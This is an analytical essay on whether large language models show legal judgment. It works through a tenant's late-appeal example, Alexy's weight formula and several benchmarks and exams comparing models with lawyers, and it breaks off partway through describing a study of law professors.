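# Where Large Language Models Fall Short of Human Experts in Legal Practice

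## Legal judgment and how language models produce legal answers

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Lawyers use them to research the law, review contracts and draft documents, and people who cannot afford a lawyer ask them for advice. The text they produce is now competent, but researchers disagree about whether the models also have legal judgment, which is roughly the ability to decide well where the written law does not settle the matter. Some think models can state the law but lack this judgment. Others think models already meet the standard of the profession. Still others think a model should not decide cases, however good its answers are.

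Legal judgment is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer loses an eviction case. The law gives her 30 days to appeal, but she files on day 32 because a court clerk told her the wrong date. The landlord asks the court to dismiss the appeal.

### Rules, standards and equity

The 30-day limit is a rule, meaning a legal norm that fixes the outcome once someone has established the facts it specifies. Day 32 is past the limit, so the appeal is late. Establishing the facts can take work. In an English housing appeal on The National Archives website, the applicant had 21 days from when she learned of the council's decision, and she filed on 18 January. Judge Hellman therefore had to find out whether the decision had reached the applicant on or after 28 December. Once the judge had that date, deciding whether the appeal was on time required no weighing.

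The English statute also allows a late appeal if there was "a good reason" for the delay, and American courts often require "good cause". These phrases are standards, which leave whoever applies them to weigh the circumstances. They come with no list of good reasons, so courts must repeatedly decide what counts. Scott's *When is a reason a good reason* analyses two High Court rulings on the English phrase, both from 2013. In small claims, the Vermont Judiciary allows 30 days for an appeal and accepts a late one only for "excusable neglect", which it interprets strictly. A higher court there can revoke an extension that the trial court has granted.

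A judge cannot tell from the words "good cause" alone whether a clerk's mistake excuses a tenant's missed deadline. The decision requires contextual judgment, which means deciding how a legal norm applies in light of the particular facts, purposes and people involved. Here the judge would consider whether the printed notice carried the right date, how quickly the tenant acted once she learned of the error, and what purpose the deadline serves.

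The decision also involves a value trade-off, in which serving one legitimate aim means sacrificing another. The landlord has won and is entitled to rely on the judgment, but the tenant stands to lose her home without a second hearing. A similar conflict arose in a Massachusetts case, where the tenant was late with his answer to the eviction claim rather than with an appeal. According to the Boston Bar Association's *Morse v. Ortiz-Vazquez*, the state's Appeals Court held that the trial court should have accepted the late answer, because it had to "correctly balance the legitimate interests of both parties". About 91% of defendants in the state's Housing Court eviction cases had no lawyer in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, so the tenant in the example is typical.

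Some deadlines have no exception for good cause. The tenant can then only hope for equity, which means departing from a legal rule or softening it because applying it strictly would be unjust in her case, and she might not get it. *The Supreme Court's Most Kafkaesque Decision* (Dorf, 2007) describes a prisoner, Keith Bowles, who filed his appeal two days late but one day before the date a federal judge had mistakenly given him. The appeal was his one chance to have a federal appeals court correct what he said were errors behind his murder conviction. In *Bowles v. Russell*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority treated the deadline as jurisdictional, a limit on the court's power to hear the case at all, and held that it had no authority to create equitable exceptions to such limits. Not having a lawyer may not excuse a late filing either. The National Law Review's *Those Appealing Zoning Board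 Decisions Must Comply With 20-Day Period* reports on a Massachusetts man who was also two days late and asked for sympathy because he had no legal education, but the court held that it had no power to hear him.

The majority in *Bowles* came close to formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy, fairness or consequences. This approach has serious arguments in its favor. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote, as the New York Times reported, that Congress should provide the remedy if people think such rules inequitable. Meanwhile, everyone can read the deadline and plan around it. Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, called it "intolerable" for the judicial system to treat people this way.

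Legal realism is formalism's rival. Realists hold that rules alone seldom explain what judges do, and that policy, consequences and a judge's own sense of fairness strongly influence decisions, whether or not the judge acknowledges this in the written opinion. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes realists as resolving unclear cases by making new rules through a "realistic balancing of policies and interests". A realist would point to *Bowles*, in which nine justices read the same statute and split five to four.

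The tenant also needs institutional knowledge, meaning how courts, agencies, firms and opponents behave in practice, including what nobody has written down. Some of it is written down. The Massachusetts Trial Court's *Small Claims Standards* require clerks to accept an appeal even when it looks late, so in a small claims case a clerk's discouraging remark does not end the matter. Under the state's *Guide for eviction appeals to Appellate Division*, she must pay a $180 fee or ask the court to waive it. She also has ten days from the judgment to seek a waiver of the appeal bond, a separate payment that can end her appeal even if the lateness does not. A housing lawyer who appears in that court every week could tell her whether this judge forgives a clerk's error and whether the landlord's lawyer usually drops the point in exchange for a moving-out date, which she probably could not learn from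 a law library.

### A formula for balancing

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to write down what a judge does when two principles collide. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, separates two operations in applying law. Subsumption brings a case under a rule by a chain of deduction: appeals filed after day 30 fail, this appeal came on day 32, so it fails. Balancing decides between principles that pull in different directions, and Alexy argues that it too has a structure, which he calls the weight formula:

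weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line of the formula covers the principle that a decision would harm, and the bottom line covers the principle it would protect. *I* is the seriousness of the interference with the harmed principle in this case or, for the protected principle, the harm that would follow if the court held back. *W* is a principle's importance apart from any case. The right to life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to act. *R* is the reliability of the factual premises. Alexy grades interference and abstract weight (*I* and *W*) as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and reliability as certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The harmed principle prevails if the result is above 1 and gives way if it is below 1.

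Alexy designed the formula for constitutional rights, but it fits the tenant's case well enough. The decision being tested is the dismissal of her appeal, which harms her right to be heard but protects the certainty of judgments. In this example, both principles have a moderate abstract weight of 2, and three judges grade the other variables.

| How the judge sees the case | Right to be heard | Certainty | Result |
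|---|---|---|---|
| Her home is at stake, and two days cost the landlord little | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4: the appeal goes ahead |
| Her grounds of appeal are thin, and flexible deadlines hurt everyone who relies on them | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | ½: dismissal stands |
| The same, but the harm from flexible deadlines is only plausible | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 × ½ = 4 | 1: stalemate |

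All three judges do the simple arithmetic correctly but disagree about the grades, and assigning the grades is the legal judgment in question. In the stalemate, Alexy accepts that balancing gives no answer and leaves room for discretion.

The outcome of a real case depended on a single grade in this way. The German satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression (4). It rated the first insult as moderate at most (2) and refused damages for it, because the magazine had given several other people joke surnames in the same style. It rated the second as serious (4), because the word humiliated a severely disabled man, and upheld the damages for it. Alexy concedes that the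 grade for the first insult is debatable. If that insult were also rated serious, the magazine would no longer have a clear win on it.

Alexy's critics see this as the whole problem. He quotes Jürgen Habermas, who argues that judges weigh arbitrarily or out of habit because no rational standards for weighing exist, and Bernhard Schlink, who argues that balancing comes down to subjective evaluation. Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* sets out a related objection, that some principles cannot be compared at all, which would leave the formula with nothing to divide. Alexy answers that judges compare the importance of both principles from a common standpoint, the constitution, and give reasons for their grades that others can attack. This answer seems right but incomplete. The formula shows a critic exactly which grade to attack, but it does not supply the grades, and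 Alexy himself says that its real premises are "not numbers but judgments".

Courts also tend to leave out some of the grades. Alexy infers a missing one from a German ruling that upheld a ban on cannabis. The court called the legislature's factual assumptions merely "maintainable", which he scores at ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the public health side of the formula is then only 4 × ½ = 2. Since the court upheld the ban, it cannot have regarded the interference with liberty (certain, so R = 1) as more than moderate. Anyone reading the judgment has to infer that grade, and so does a language model.

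### How a model arrives at an answer

Training begins with an enormous collection of text that includes statutes, judgments, textbooks and forum posts. The model reads a passage and predicts the next fragment. Software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that produce its output, to make a better prediction more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model will continue "numerosity, commonality, typicality" with "adequacy", which completes the four requirements for a class action in American federal courts. It learns this from the many documents that repeat the list, not from a rule that someone programmed. It learns the tone and layout of judicial opinions in the same way. It also learns how judges justify their decisions, though critics argue that published opinions hide how judges actually reach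 those decisions.

After this first stage, called pretraining, a model has been trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers train it further on human feedback. People write good answers for it to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from those choices to predict what people prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose solutions can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is the effort to make a model behave as people intend.

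Answers about the tenant's 30-day limit are easy to check against an answer key, but questions about "good cause" often have no key. The reward then has to depend on which answer raters prefer, and raters can prefer an answer for its clarity or confidence as well as for how well it weighs the relevant considerations.

After training, users can still change a model's answer through the prompt, the text they give it with their question. A prompt can hold instructions, the facts of the case and a few worked examples. It can also break the problem into steps, such as finding the deadline, then finding the exceptions, then applying them. Linna and Linna think this suits tasks with a clear sequence and fails where a judge must weigh several factors at once. Another method has the model develop arguments for and against each reading of a word like "reasonable" before it chooses one. This lays out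 the considerations, but the model still has to decide how much weight each deserves.

In retrieval, software searches a collection of statutes and cases and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, so the model need not rely on memory. Linna and Linna report that this greatly reduces invented content without eliminating it. They also warn that common search methods look for similar meaning, which is not the same as legal similarity. A search on the tenant's facts could easily return *Bowles*, in which a litigant misled by the court filed two days late. But *Bowles* interprets a federal statute and does not settle what a state court may do with an eviction appeal.

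Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on legal documents. This helps it handle legal vocabulary and structure but may make it worse at other tasks. Linna and Linna doubt that any of these methods is enough to handle open-ended terms, since no reference work defines "reasonable" for every context. They base this view on what judges need and did not test models.

### Closed legal questions

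Where the law does supply an answer, progress is easy to measure, and the standard test is LegalBench. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them the work of legal professionals, and sorted them by the kind of reasoning they require:

- **Issue-spotting.** Someone writes on a forum that social services want a year of their bank information. Does the post concern public benefits?
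- **Rule-recall.** What are the four requirements for a class action?
- **Rule-conclusion.** Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Does the commercial code for goods govern the contract, or the common law? The prompt includes the relevant rule.
- **Rule-application.** The same sort of problem, but the model must explain itself, and a person with legal training checks the explanation for errors and for actual inference.
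- **Interpretation.** Does this contract clause give one party a right to audit the other?
- **Rhetorical understanding.** Does this sentence from a judicial opinion define a term?

Interpretation makes up nearly three-quarters of the 162 tasks in Guha and colleagues' benchmark. In 112 of the tasks, the model chooses between two answers, so random guessing would get about half of those right. Guha and colleagues kept to questions with objectively correct answers and left out those on which "reasonable minds may differ". Whether day 32 falls outside a 30-day limit would therefore fit the benchmark, but whether a clerk's mistake is good cause for missing that limit would not.

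In a 2023 evaluation, the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4, averaged 89.9 out of 100 on rule-conclusion tasks, which supplied the legal rule, and 59.2 on rule-recall tasks, which required it to remember the rule. This gap is a good reason to use retrieval to give models the relevant law. Weaker models of the time made stranger mistakes, such as GPT-3.5's claim that two parties were not from different states because they were "both from different states".

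Scores are now higher and close together. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranks the model first of 151 and gives its score a margin of ±0.33 points, so the order of the top three means little. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 87.03%, so the gain over most of a year is about 1.5 points. The models may be nearing a ceiling, but a single overall percentage doesn't show how much of the remaining 11% is due to model error and how much to a doubtful answer key. The 2023 scores can't safely be subtracted from the new ones, because Guha and colleagues averaged each kind of reasoning separately, while Vals AI publishes a single figure. Some of the improvement may also come from memorization,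 since the tasks have been public since 2023 and Guha and colleagues warned then that some might already have leaked into the training data.

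## The view that models know the law but lack legal judgment

A model can score well on closed questions and still have poor legal judgment. For example, it could answer all of LegalBench correctly but have no sound way of deciding whether a tenant's appeal should go ahead. Some researchers think current models are roughly like this, and that making them larger will not help much.

Proponents of this view argue that a program that learns from text can learn the law, because statutes and court rulings are text. Lawyers acquire much of their judgment in other ways, such as watching a judge lose patience with an argument or seeing a client ruined by a point that looked minor on paper, and few of them write down what they learn. On this view, a model improves quickly at stating the law, and this improvement shows up on tests with answer keys. The model also learns to write like a judge, which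 makes its bad decisions harder to spot.

If models know the law but lack legal judgment, the gap between them and lawyers should be small on questions that only require knowing a provision. It should be large on questions that require applying the provision to messy facts, choosing between conflicting values or deciding under uncertainty, and giving the model more law to read should do little to close it. Such a gap could have several explanations, which need separate evidence because each would call for a different remedy.

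### Why text might not teach judgment

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor there, described the "paradox of the official story". The reasons judges give publicly often differ from how they reach their decisions. Models learn from the public reasons, so they may reproduce the rhetoric of judging without the considerations behind it.

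Suppose a judge excuses the tenant's two-day delay. Her opinion will discuss good cause and both parties' interests, but it probably won't mention that a higher court has reversed her twice this year for being too strict, or that she distrusts this landlord. Posner particularly emphasizes such pressures, noting that courts sit in hierarchies, deal with other courts and respond, directly or indirectly, to politics. In experiments by Posner and his collaborators, models followed the legal rule more strictly than human judges did, as one would expect if the models had learned only the official reasons. Law students, who have also read far more opinions than they have seen decisions being made, lean the same way.

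The premise is too strong, though, because training text also includes memoirs, news reports, lawyers' blogs and a century of realist writing about what influences judges. Some of what judges leave out is also prejudice or fatigue rather than wisdom, and a model that never learned it would differ from human judges without necessarily judging worse. Posner also objects that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, but by his own account the same is true of judges.

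To test this explanation, researchers would need cases whose outcome depends on something the opinions omit, such as one judge's habit of forgiving clerks' errors. If the explanation is right, lawyers who appear before that judge should predict the outcomes better than a model does, and their advantage should shrink once the model receives the missing material, such as the lawyers' notes or the judge's unpublished orders. If the model still did worse with that material in its prompt, something else would be causing the gap.

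Another explanation is that models reproduce the form of legal writing from patterns in text. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *LexGenius* that models "replicate the form of law without truly understanding it". A natural test is to change the wording of a case while keeping its legal substance, and then change the substance while keeping nearly all the wording. An examiner could retell the tenant's story in slang, which should not affect the answer. The examiner could also add half a sentence to the original paragraph saying that the tenant had read the correct date on the printed notice, which probably should affect it. A model that relies on surface patterns would change its answer to the slang version and miss the added fact. Lawyers would have to answer the same pairs for comparison, because wording sways people too.

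Liu and colleagues also claim that models avoid hard choices. Training could plausibly produce this, because raters may prefer a balanced survey of both sides to a verdict they disagree with, which would teach models to hedge. But raters also like confident answers, which would teach the opposite, so the claim has to be tested directly. The test would need open questions that allow a model to decline or hedge. Researchers could count how often models and lawyers commit to an outcome, then require an outcome from both and have experts assess the decisions without knowing who made them. If the models' forced decisions were as good as the lawyers', instructing models to decide would solve most of the problem, but if they were worse, the hedging would be a symptom of poor judgment.

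### Twenty abilities in 8,385 questions

The most detailed attempt to measure the gap is the benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in December 2025. They tested twelve models on 8,385 multiple-choice questions about Chinese law, compared the results with those of six legal professionals, and concluded that models are "powerful assistants, not true counterparts".

The benchmark divides legal competence into seven dimensions: understanding, reasoning, application, ethics, language, law and society, and judicial practice. It splits these into eleven tasks, and the tasks into twenty abilities narrow enough to test directly. Legal application, for instance, is a single task with three abilities: analyzing a case, choosing and citing the relevant law, and combining laws from different fields.

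Scores are plain averages at each level:

- ability score = the percentage of that ability's questions answered correctly
- task score = the average of its ability scores
- dimension score = the average of its task scores

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that came first overall, scored 46.80, 53.00 and 37.93 on the three abilities in legal application, for an average of 45.91. Such averages can hide large differences between abilities. The same model's 62.40 for judicial practice includes 80.00 on how procedures differ between jurisdictions and 48.40 on procedural detail.

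Liu and colleagues built the questions from recent exam papers and court cases to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. They kept exam questions that had one right answer and used a language model to adapt those that had several. A language model also wrote the questions on "soft intelligence", their term for six of the abilities, including handling conflicts between law and morality and assessing the social effects of enforcing a law.

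Nine master's students in law then checked the questions. Two of them independently scored each question for legal accuracy, rigor, wording, fit with the ability being tested and whether it had only one answer. A third stepped in when their scores differed by more than two points out of five. Only questions averaging at least four were kept, and the final agreement was 99.2%. Such checking makes an answer key more reliable, but it also tends to remove the questions on which trained people disagree, where legal judgment matters most.

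The six professionals who formed the expert baseline averaged 87.78, but Liu and colleagues do not say who they were or how many questions they answered. Every human ability score is a whole number of 135ths, so each is probably based on 135 answers, compared with an average of about 419 questions per ability for the models. With samples of that size, chance could explain a difference of a point or two between a person and a model, but not the wide gaps.

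The choice of models matters more. Eight of the twelve were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, were cut-down versions of larger systems. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 64.45 and 64.17. Stronger models already existed. *PLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark from the following month, included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. The comparison therefore shows how two good open models and ten weak ones did against lawyers, but not how the best models of late 2025 would have done.

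### Where the gap is widest

Liu and colleagues write that models fall short particularly in reasoning, judicial practice and ethics, "where value judgments and contextual trade-offs are key", but their scores for DeepSeek-R1 only partly support this.

| Dimension | Professionals | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal application | 89.14 | 45.91 | 43.2 |
| Legal reasoning | 89.14 | 61.18 | 28.0 |
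| Judicial practice | 86.67 | 62.40 | 24.3 |
| Legal understanding | 89.14 | 67.35 | 21.8 |
| Legal language | 87.78 | 71.10 | 16.7 |
| Law and society | 87.41 | 72.40 | 15.0 |
| Legal ethics | 85.19 | 70.80 | 14.4 |

Ethics has the narrowest gap in the table, a third of the size of the gap in application, and it was among the two narrowest gaps for all twelve models. The pattern also holds for individual abilities. DeepSeek-R1 trailed the professionals by 8 points on managing conflicts between law and morality and by 51 on combining laws from different fields. These results do not support the claim that models do worst on value judgments.

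The evidence supports other parts of the view better. The model trailed by 41 points on judgment under uncertainty and by 39 on analyzing cases, which is close to what this field means by contextual judgment. The evidence on institutional matters is mixed. The model trailed by 39 points on procedural detail but roughly tied on how procedures differ between jurisdictions (80.0 against 79.3).

These results also cast doubt on the claim that models know the law. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 64% of the questions on the precise meaning of legal provisions, 25 points behind the professionals, and was 40 points behind on choosing and citing the right law. A model that often picks the wrong statute can give bad answers even if its judgment is sound, so some of the 43-point gap in application may come from weaker knowledge of Chinese law.

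The benchmark's ethics questions, however, neither establish a wide gap between models and lawyers on value trade-offs nor rule one out. Each question has a single correct answer, so it can only test whether the respondent knows which consideration the law already prefers. The tenant's case could not be tested this way, because none of its judges could be marked wrong. A language model also wrote the questions, which may have made them easier for other models, because similar training could lead them to similar ideas of the right answer. The professionals did slightly worse on ethics than on application, perhaps because some of the answer keys were doubtful.

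It provides even less evidence about causes. Liu and colleagues assert that models avoid complex judgments, but they instructed every model to answer with only a letter from A to D, which left no opportunity to hedge. They also attribute errors to statistical correlations, but they did not vary the wording of any question to see whether the answers changed.

Their worked example is a single question about a conflict of rights involving personality rights, which in Chinese civil law protect such things as a person's name, reputation and privacy. They say DeepSeek-R1 based its answer on the personality right, GPT-4o mini misjudged who was liable, and both relied on surface cues instead of balancing norms, facts and values. That may be a fair reading of the two models' reasoning, but one question isn't enough to tell whether a model missed the context or got the law wrong. GPT-4o mini is also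 a small model from 2024, so its error is weak evidence about models in general.

The benchmark's soft intelligence scores also generally rose with model size, so they offer little support for the idea that larger models won't help, though Liu and colleagues infer "architectural limits" from them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 58.3 with 1.5 billion parameters and 65.8 with 7 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.2 rose from 48.4 to 56.1 between its smaller and larger versions. Only Qwen3 stayed flat, at 62.2 and 62.4. The two large DeepSeek models scored highest, at about 71, compared with an average of 86.4 for the professionals.

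Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their benchmark contains only text (no scanned contracts or recordings), covers only mainland Chinese law, and does not test whether a model notices that a law has changed. They do not mention the model-written questions or the single correct answers, which limit their conclusions about judgment more than the limitations they list.

### Attempts to close the gap

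If models lack only information or practice, prompting, retrieval or further training should help. Liu and colleagues tried all three. Asking models to think step by step changed the scores of eleven of the twelve by less than a point, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 64.45 to 64.59, while GPT-4.1 nano gained five points. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap lies in "making responsible decisions amidst uncertainty" and not in reasoning.

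A simpler explanation is that most of these models had nowhere to write out their reasoning. Step-by-step prompting usually works because the model writes out intermediate steps and can use them in what it writes next. Here, the step-by-step prompt told the models to think deeply but, like the ordinary prompt, had them output a single letter. DeepSeek-R1 is built to produce reasoning before its answer whichever prompt it gets, so it had little to gain.

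For the other methods, Liu and colleagues used four Qwen models and set aside 1,280 questions for testing. They used the remaining 7,105 for training and as the collection the retrieval software searched. Fine-tuning trained a model on the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted a question several times and was rewarded for the attempts that did better than the others.

| Model | Main test | Before changes, 1,280 questions | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
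|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 47.60 | 48.53 | 34.66 | 51.49 | 52.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.68 | 58.45 | 52.22 | 55.86 | 55.93 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.56 | 29.32 | 37.67 | 51.30 | 51.01 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 55.93 | 27.86 | 45.78 | 56.84 | 55.04 |

Training nearly doubled the measured scores of the two Qwen3 models, probably because something had gone wrong with the starting measurement, such as answers in a format the scoring software could not read. Both models started this experiment close to the 25% that guessing would produce, although they had scored 53.56 and 55.93 on the full set of questions. After training, they scored about what they had on the full set. The smallest of the four models did gain three or four points, and the strongest got worse with every method.

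The retrieval result is even weaker evidence. The software searched other exam-style questions rather than statutes, so a model received a few similar questions about different facts. Unsurprisingly, this hurt the performance of both Qwen2.5 models, but it does not show how a model performs when given the relevant law.

### Writing a judgment under exam conditions

Multiple-choice questions cannot test whether a model can decide a case and justify the decision. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, where they gave three models the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Human candidates need a law degree, a professional qualification such as the attorneys' or judges' exam, and at least five years of relevant experience.

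The exam begins with 50 single-choice questions worth 100 points in total. Candidates then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts, also worth 100 points. The judgment needs at least 50 points and must contain no fundamental error. The last part is an interview worth up to 30 points, which the models did not take.

Karp and colleagues ran the models after the human candidates had finished. The researchers did not know the questions in advance, kept to the same time limits and submitted the models' first output without corrections. The official examining commission, which, according to gov.pl, included the Chamber's president and vice-president, marked the work by its usual standards. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. All three could draw on retrieved rulings, summaries and statutory commentary,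 while the human candidates worked from memory.

On the single-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40% because limits on how fast the team could send it requests let it complete only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. The examiners had expected more than 90%, and they speculated that a person with the statutes at hand would have scored perfectly. Better retrieval might have narrowed the gap. When the team later tried a simpler search that used both the question and the answer options, GPT-4.1 scored 84%, compared with 72% without retrieval.

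The written judgments went much worse.

| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logical flow | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |

All three models failed, and the commission said that fundamental errors would have disqualified them whatever their totals. The most striking scores were the zeros for legal provisions, where the models cited articles that do not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point. GPT-4.1 also filled its reasoning with rulings that had little to do with the case. Yet its text looked professional enough that the commission at first took it for legally sound, and a tired lawyer could easily make the same mistake.

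In this case, a public buyer had rejected a contractor's bid because one of its documents was incomplete. Article 107(2) of Poland's procurement statute generally requires a buyer to ask for missing documents, but Article 107(3) makes an exception for documents that affect how the buyer scores competing bids. According to the official answer, this document did not affect the scoring, so the buyer should have asked for the missing part and the contractor wins. The commission found that Claude and Bielik had misread Article 107(3), while GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that the facts did not contain.

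Choosing between those two paragraphs takes contextual judgment because the choice depends on what the document was for. Much of the rest of the official answer applies rules. For example, the deadline for the appeal fell on Saturday 3 May, so it moved to Monday 5 May. The contractor had paid a fee of 20,000 zlotys when 15,000 was due, and the buyer owes 18,760 zlotys in costs. The exam therefore supports the claim that these models were poor at fitting law to facts, but it doesn't test how they handle value trade-offs, because no part of the answer involves one like that in the tenant's case.

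Posner's explanation fits this result poorly. The exam gives little credit for the right outcome and a great deal for identifying the right provisions and using them to justify the decision. This justification is the official account of a decision, and models trained on published opinions should have learned it better than any other part of judging. Claude failed on the reasons even though its ruling was largely correct.

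One error does fit Posner's view better. In discussing limitations, Karp and colleagues say that all three models named a panel of three members although the case provided for one (their summary of the commission's comments on Claude describes the opposite mistake). Three members is the statutory default for contracts above the European Union's value thresholds, but the Chamber's president can assign a single member instead. One member sat alone in 87% of the appeals heard in 2025, even though most appeals concerned contracts above the thresholds, according to the Chamber's annual report (Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza, *Informacja o działalności Krajowej Izby Odwoławczej w 2025 roku*, 2026). Someone who knew the statute but not the Chamber's practice might well write "three". However, the facts of the case pointed to one, and Karp and colleagues attribute the error to gaps in their own technical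 team's procedural knowledge.

This exam gives the best support for the idea that models copy legal form. GPT-4.1 earned 18 of 20 points for the construction of its judgment and none for the law in it. But the team's software wrote the section on formal requirements from ready-made sentences, so some of the good form was not the model's work. The retrieval software also searched for similar wording, so it sometimes returned provisions from entirely different statutes that shared a vocabulary. Some of the zeros may therefore reflect the search more than the model's legal ability. Repeating the exam with the right articles already in the prompt would separate the two effects. All three models produced a ruling rather than avoiding the hard choice, even though the software allowed them to mark an allegation as undecidable.

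The same models did very well on closed tasks. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues had them extract dates, fees, deadlines and similar details from 101 cases, and GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. They see the same contrast in Brazil, where Freitas and Gomes found in 2023 that ChatGPT passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did poorly on the stage that requires drafting a petition. These older models repeatedly knew the rule but failed to apply it in writing, as the view predicts.

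Karp and colleagues report no human scores, but the results of that year's competition give a rough expert baseline. The Chamber had 13 places to fill, and only six people qualified. Urząd Zamówień Publicznych's *Informacja o zakończeniu postępowania kwalifikacyjnego dla kandydatów na członków Krajowej Izby Odwoławczej*, the procurement office's notice of the results, lists their totals, which range from 138.8 to 188.6 out of 230. Even with a perfect interview, the lowest-scoring of the six must have earned at least 108.8 on the two written parts, and the highest-scoring at least 158.6. GPT-4.1 scored 111 (74 + 37) on those parts. Its total was thus not very far from a successful candidate's, but its 37 points for the judgment were 13 short of a pass.

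The commission knew it was marking the work of models, because legal restrictions on releasing the questions prevented blind marking, and this may have made it harsher. Its members replied that the texts were so much worse than the human ones that knowing made no difference. A model grader that Karp and colleagues tried on the same judgments gave far higher marks, but that difference reflects the grader more than the commission. The team had only one lawyer advising it and did not fine-tune any of the models for Polish law.

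Nobody seems to have published a newer model's score on either test. OIRP Kraków's *MFiG ogłosił postępowanie kwalifikacyjne do Krajowej Izby Odwoławczej* (2026) announced another round of recruitment to the Chamber in June 2026, for nine posts, but there is no sign so far of an AI entry. In China, *ChJGBench* (2026) has moved from multiple choice to writing whole judgments, which is closer to what the Polish commission marked. The low scores on both exams come from models that developers have since replaced. Until someone gives current models the same questions, the prediction that better models will show the same gap remains untested on these exams.

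## The view that models already meet the professional standard

The Polish examiners could mark GPT-4.1 down because they had an official answer, but many legal questions have none. Two good lawyers can disagree about whether a clerk's mistake is good cause for the tenant's late appeal, and neither has to be wrong. People who think models already meet the professional standard start from questions like this. They argue that when no single answer is correct, a good answer is one that experts recognize as good. They would therefore test a model by showing experts its answers next to lawyers' answers, without names, and asking which they prefer.

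They also want models compared with real lawyers rather than ideal ones. Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, made this case in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) as a thought experiment, when he thought AI legal analysis was in its infancy. He proposed a "Modified John Henry Test", named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill and won. A program and, say, ten average practitioners would do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts would assess the results without knowing which were the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average practitioner. It needn't beat the best one, because the railroad could never have hired a whole team of men as good as John Henry. The program's method doesn't matter as long as its answers are what people need.

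The right benchmark for a program is the average performance of the people it would replace. A company with billions at stake in a deal might hire first-rate translators, so it should hold translation software to their level. A tenant probably has no lawyer, so the realistic alternative to a model may be a forum post.

Volokh's most disputed step is to measure quality by persuasion, for judicial opinions as well as lawyers' briefs. He reasons that if an argument persuades the expert panel, the panel has concluded that the result is correct. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects that such experiments instead prove that a program can produce "persuasive, law-like rhetoric" without doing any legal reasoning. The Polish exam gives this objection some support, since GPT-4.1's judgment fooled the commission at first, though the commission did find the errors. Expert preference is probably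 a good measure only when the experts know the subject and have time to check the work rather than skim it.

Appellate lawyer Unikowsky applied the same standard in *Automating oral argument*, writing that a robot lawyer would be "an above-average Supreme Court advocate". He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had recently argued before the Court, then asked it the justices' actual questions. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the result striking but add that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Unikowsky also knew which advocate was the machine, so his verdict didn't come from the kind of blind comparison that Volokh had in mind.

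### Sixteen professors and forty questions

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, came much closer to it. They invited all sixty professors who had taught first-year contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen, from fourteen American law schools, took part. Each wrote eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose forty of these, ten of each type:

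- **Recall of a case or code.** Why did the court treat a store's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first?
- **Recall of doctrine.** Does a counteroffer end the original offer?
- **Hypotheticals.** Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway there. Can the winner insist on the prize?
- **Policy.** Why can't a person who makes an offer stipulate that silence will count as acceptance?

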